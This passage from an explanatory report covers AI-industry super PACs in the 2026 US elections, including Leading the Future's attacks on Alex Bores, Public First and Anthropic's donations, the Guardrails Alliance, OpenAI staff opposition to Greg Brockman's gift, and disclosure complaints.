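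Bores gained support during the campaign. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported three polls in March, each paid for by someone with a stake in the race. Public First's poll had him leading with 20 percent, while the polls for Leading the Future and George Conway, a rival candidate, both had him at 11 percent. All three figures were well below his final share.

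However, $19 million of advertising in his favor also ran between the start of the attacks and the primary, which could explain much of the rise without any backlash. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Public First and Larsen might have spent far less on a little-known state legislator if Leading the Future had not attacked him. The attacks may well have helped Bores by drawing that spending, even if every attack ad lost him votes.

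Local politics may have mattered more than either side's ads. Nadler and Hochul both endorsed Lasher, who had worked for each of them. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also endorsed Lasher and put $10 million behind him. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher was expected to win, and cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. Bores's years at Palantir might have hurt him with some Democrats even without the ads.

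No published study has tried to isolate the ads' effect on the primary. The four-point margin is small enough that $8 million of attacks could have decided the race, but Bores's own supporters may also have nearly won it for him. The day after the vote, Moore (2026) wrote in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt him.

The effect on other politicians is just as hard to measure. Leading the Future attacked the author of the RAISE Act and left a co-sponsor alone, so a cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for AI regulation but dangerous to lead on it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, drew the same conclusion. Bores claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, though he named no one. But Doug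 Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate on the same day Bores lost. Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and criticized AI super PACs in his campaign.

### The other races

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races, but more than a third went to two, Bores's primary and the South Carolina Senate race. It spent an average of about $500,000 on each of the other 48.

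Many of the recipients were sitting members of Congress who would have been hard to beat anyway. The network spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and nearly $1 million on Joseph Morelle, both New York Democrats. In May it endorsed Representatives Val Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, who both won their primaries. It also backed candidates in some less certain races for open seats, including two former representatives from Illinois trying to return to the House. Melissa Bean won her primary with $1.1 million in support, while Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his with $1.4 million, according to a map by the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the network.

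Few voters would have learned from the ads what the network wanted. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat and found that many did not mention AI. The networks also tailored their messages to each party's voters. Leading the Future funded both an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA" and one calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs ran ads in Texas that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

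The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then pulled back. In late October, Sledge compared their filings with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The final share was probably slightly higher. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Sledge's sources think the networks retreated because they realized how unpopular AI was becoming. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." This is plausible, but spending on safe seats was part of the plan from the start, as it was for Fairshake. That plan does not explain why Leading the Future made so few large bets on riskier races. It did not run out of money, since it finished the election with just over $20 million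 in the bank.

Leading the Future spent heavily in only one close general election, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Stan, or $5.2 million, according to a later count by Citation Needed. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The nickname had some basis, as part of the money came from Building the Future, the network's pro-data-center arm. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures across the country. But Republicans did badly in general, and Graham might have lost even if data centers had not been an issue. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost.

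Vlasto and Moffatt of Leading the Future said in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that they chose whom to support based on "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI." By that standard, spending $500,000 on a safe incumbent can make sense even if it changes no votes. The group says that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong." It did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails."

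White found that AI super PACs, like crypto super PACs, backed the winners in safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to supporting candidates who lost.

### Is preemption any closer?

Leading the Future wants a federal law overriding state AI rules, but Congress has still not passed one. Two attempts failed in 2025, including the moratorium that the Senate removed. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered "onerous." Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later (Levi, Cruz Melendez et al., 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike down the RAISE Act.

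The elections have not yet changed this. In December 2026, Transformer compared the three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. None of them would override stronger state laws.

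## How did AI safety advocates, OpenAI staff and watchdogs respond?

AI safety advocates responded to Leading the Future mainly by building a similar network. Two former members of Congress founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who favor AI regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit and says none of it can be used for elections. Unions and tech workers later formed a smaller super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which distanced itself from the wealthy donors on both sides. At OpenAI, employees objected to Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he dropped a second $25 million gift. The Campaign Legal Center criticized both sides and filed a complaint with the FEC about how Leading the Future pays its bills.

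### Public First and its candidates

Former Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First and organized it much like Leading the Future. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, works on policy and public education, while three super PACs handle elections. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, supports both.

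The network wants AI companies to tell the public more about their work, and it supports rules for the most serious risks and export controls on AI chips. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), it opposes preemption of state AI laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard. Its dispute with Leading the Future is therefore about how much a national law should require before it replaces state laws.

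Public First Action said on June 30, 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. That period included the New York primary that Alex Bores lost. Its organizers credited a backlash against attacks on candidates who support regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's first gift accounts for about a quarter of the total. The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors, so it's hard to tell how much of the $20 million came from people angry about the attacks and how much from a few wealthy supporters.

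By October the network had spent about $24 million on elections, nearly all of it in primaries. Roughly half supported Bores. The next-largest sum, $3.5 million, supported Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. Excluding the money for Bores, the network split its spending almost evenly between the parties, with about $6.5 million for eight Republicans and $6.3 million for five Democrats.

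Public First's network had mixed results at best. The candidate it spent the most on lost, as did most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest November races. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, but the network had spent about $260,000 on him, a small fraction of what Fairshake spent on the same race.

Like its rival, Public First often advertised on subjects other than AI. One of its ads supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, praised her work on children's online safety. Blackburn had also opposed an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. In July the nonprofit announced a separate $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is more than half of what the network had spent on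 candidates by October.

### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026. In early coverage, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the company would spend the money to back candidates, and so did the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

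The company described its first gift differently when it announced another $20 million on July 21. Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were only for the group's public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." This restriction covers state and local races as well as federal ones. Public First Action can still use the money for issue advertisements, which discuss a policy without asking viewers to vote for anyone.

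Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five other employees gave more than $2.2 million that can be used in elections, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei gave $1 million of that to the Public First super PAC.

| Source | Recipient | Amount | Can it pay for election work? |
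|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No, according to Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, reported July 2026 | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Five other Anthropic employees, reported July 2026 | Public First super PAC | More than $1.2 million | Yes |
| Anthropic employees, from April 2026 | AnthroPAC | Up to $5,000 each per year | Yes |

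AnthroPAC, the last recipient in the table, is an ordinary political action committee rather than a super PAC. It can give directly to candidates, and it planned to support both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Leading the Future claims that "Anthropic and its allies" put $21 million behind Bores. If Public First Action kept to the condition on the $40 million, none of Anthropic's own gifts paid for that campaign, but outsiders have little way to check whether it did. Even if it did, a nonprofit that can cover its policy staff and issue ads with Anthropic's money has more left from other donors to spend on elections.

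Anthropic said it doubled its support because AI models, including its own Mythos, were becoming more powerful and their risks were growing. Axios (2026) quotes the company as wanting to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate."

### The Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance launched on June 18, 2026, five days before the New York primary. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, started it with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the election cycle, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). The group argued that people who build AI or have to live with it should be able to support regulation without relying on one AI company's money to fight another's.

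In October the Guardrails Alliance bought its first general-election ads, spending $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) identifies them as Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist, so by opposing him the alliance also sided with the left in a contest within the Democratic coalition.

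The same day, the related group Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The method was close to Fairshake's, though the donors were different.

### Was it right to answer money with money?

Supporters of these groups argue that if attacks go unanswered, legislators will learn not to regulate AI. A state legislator who expects $8 million in hostile advertising and no help has a strong reason not to sponsor the next safety bill. Sherrod Brown's 2024 defeat gave them a precedent, since no group of Fairshake's size was ready to defend the next critic of crypto. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, also published a case for supporting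 Bores.

The defense of Bores at least made attacking him more expensive. He later told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future spent almost nothing against any other federal candidate, which fits the supporters' theory that a costly fight would discourage another one. But the network may also have decided that one example was enough, or that anti-regulation ads were a bad investment once voters had turned against data centers.

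Critics see a contest between companies in which the public had little say. Micah Lasher treated the two sides alike in his victory speech. The Campaign Legal Center also groups OpenAI, Anthropic and their leading investors and executives as "Big AI," and argues that their money drowns out everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Even Public First, the pro-regulation network, focused mainly on advanced models, chips and state powers rather than data centers, the AI issue that bothered many voters most.

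A commercial rivalry also lies behind the two networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an October interview with Politico that his company and Anthropic disagree deeply about regulation. He supports limits and testing for the most advanced models but opposes licensing for models a generation or two behind them. He also called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Altman was describing a competitor, so his remarks are better evidence of the rivalry than of what Anthropic wants.

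The charge that Anthropic was only buying an advantage is weaker for the RAISE Act than for many other rules, because the act's heaviest duties apply to Anthropic but not to its small competitors. A company can still gain from rules that require what it already does, and chip export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But Leading the Future and Public First wanted different laws, and that difference matters to the public regardless of their donors' motives.

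The critics have a stronger case about the process. A legislator facing both networks has to consider the reactions of two sets of very rich donors, and many of Public First Action's donors are anonymous. Refusing to compete would still have left legislators with one set to worry about, at least until Congress or the courts changed the rules on election spending.

### OpenAI's staff and Brockman's second gift

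Leading the Future had announced that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026 it said the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but the money had still not arrived by the end of June.

By then, OpenAI employees were criticizing the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity, and in a May interview said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. But he was still OpenAI's president, so this did not fully separate the company from the ads.

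The dispute peaked in June, but the public learned the details only at the end of September. According to internal Slack messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about the company's political views for employees on June 1. The published post said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." Ten days after it appeared, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction. He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time," according to Stan.

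The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the reversal. Brockman's message supports this, since he said he was concerned about the effect on employees. But the payment was already more than two months late when he wrote the message, so he may have had doubts before the June exchange. His wording also left him free to donate later.

Employees also backed their objections with money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political giving lined up with Anthropic's. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. This was less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had withheld, so the withdrawal changed the balance of money far more.

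Altman went further than Brockman in public. He told Politico in October that political spending would not make people feel better about AI, that many in the industry were not listening to the public's concerns, and that he had stopped giving to candidates. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treats his remarks as an admission that the industry's election spending had failed.

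Altman had good reason to distance OpenAI from a super PAC that had angered the company's employees. His point about public opinion is plausible, but Leading the Future's spending may still have achieved its main aim, which was to influence members of Congress. They can respond to a donor's money even when voters dislike it.

### Complaints about methods

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint over Leading the Future's payments through newly formed companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge later put the sum at more than $30 million and found that the companies were Delaware corporations.

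The complaint matters because super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them. If a committee pays a new company, and that company pays the firms that make and place the ads, the public may see only the first payment. That makes it harder to learn who worked on a campaign, what the ads cost and whether the same consultants also worked for a candidate.

The watchdog alleges that the arrangement breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Political committees often hire consultants who hire other firms, so using a middleman does not by itself prove a violation, and much depends on what the new companies did. Leading the Future did not respond when Sledge asked for comment. No FEC ruling had been reported by the end of October, but the commission must generally keep complaints confidential until it closes them, so the lack of a reported ruling is weak evidence either way.

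Critics also objected that Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, paid social media influencers. This is a common form of advertising, and the main objection is that viewers may mistake a paid message for a personal opinion. Another complaint concerns fake accounts that posed as critics, which the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported on separately. These are more deceptive because the speaker is invented too.

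FEC filings are unlikely to reveal much about either practice, because a video about competition with China or the benefits of AI doesn't have to mention a candidate. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules so that voters can trace the money. Such rules would also reveal more of the donors behind Public First Action.
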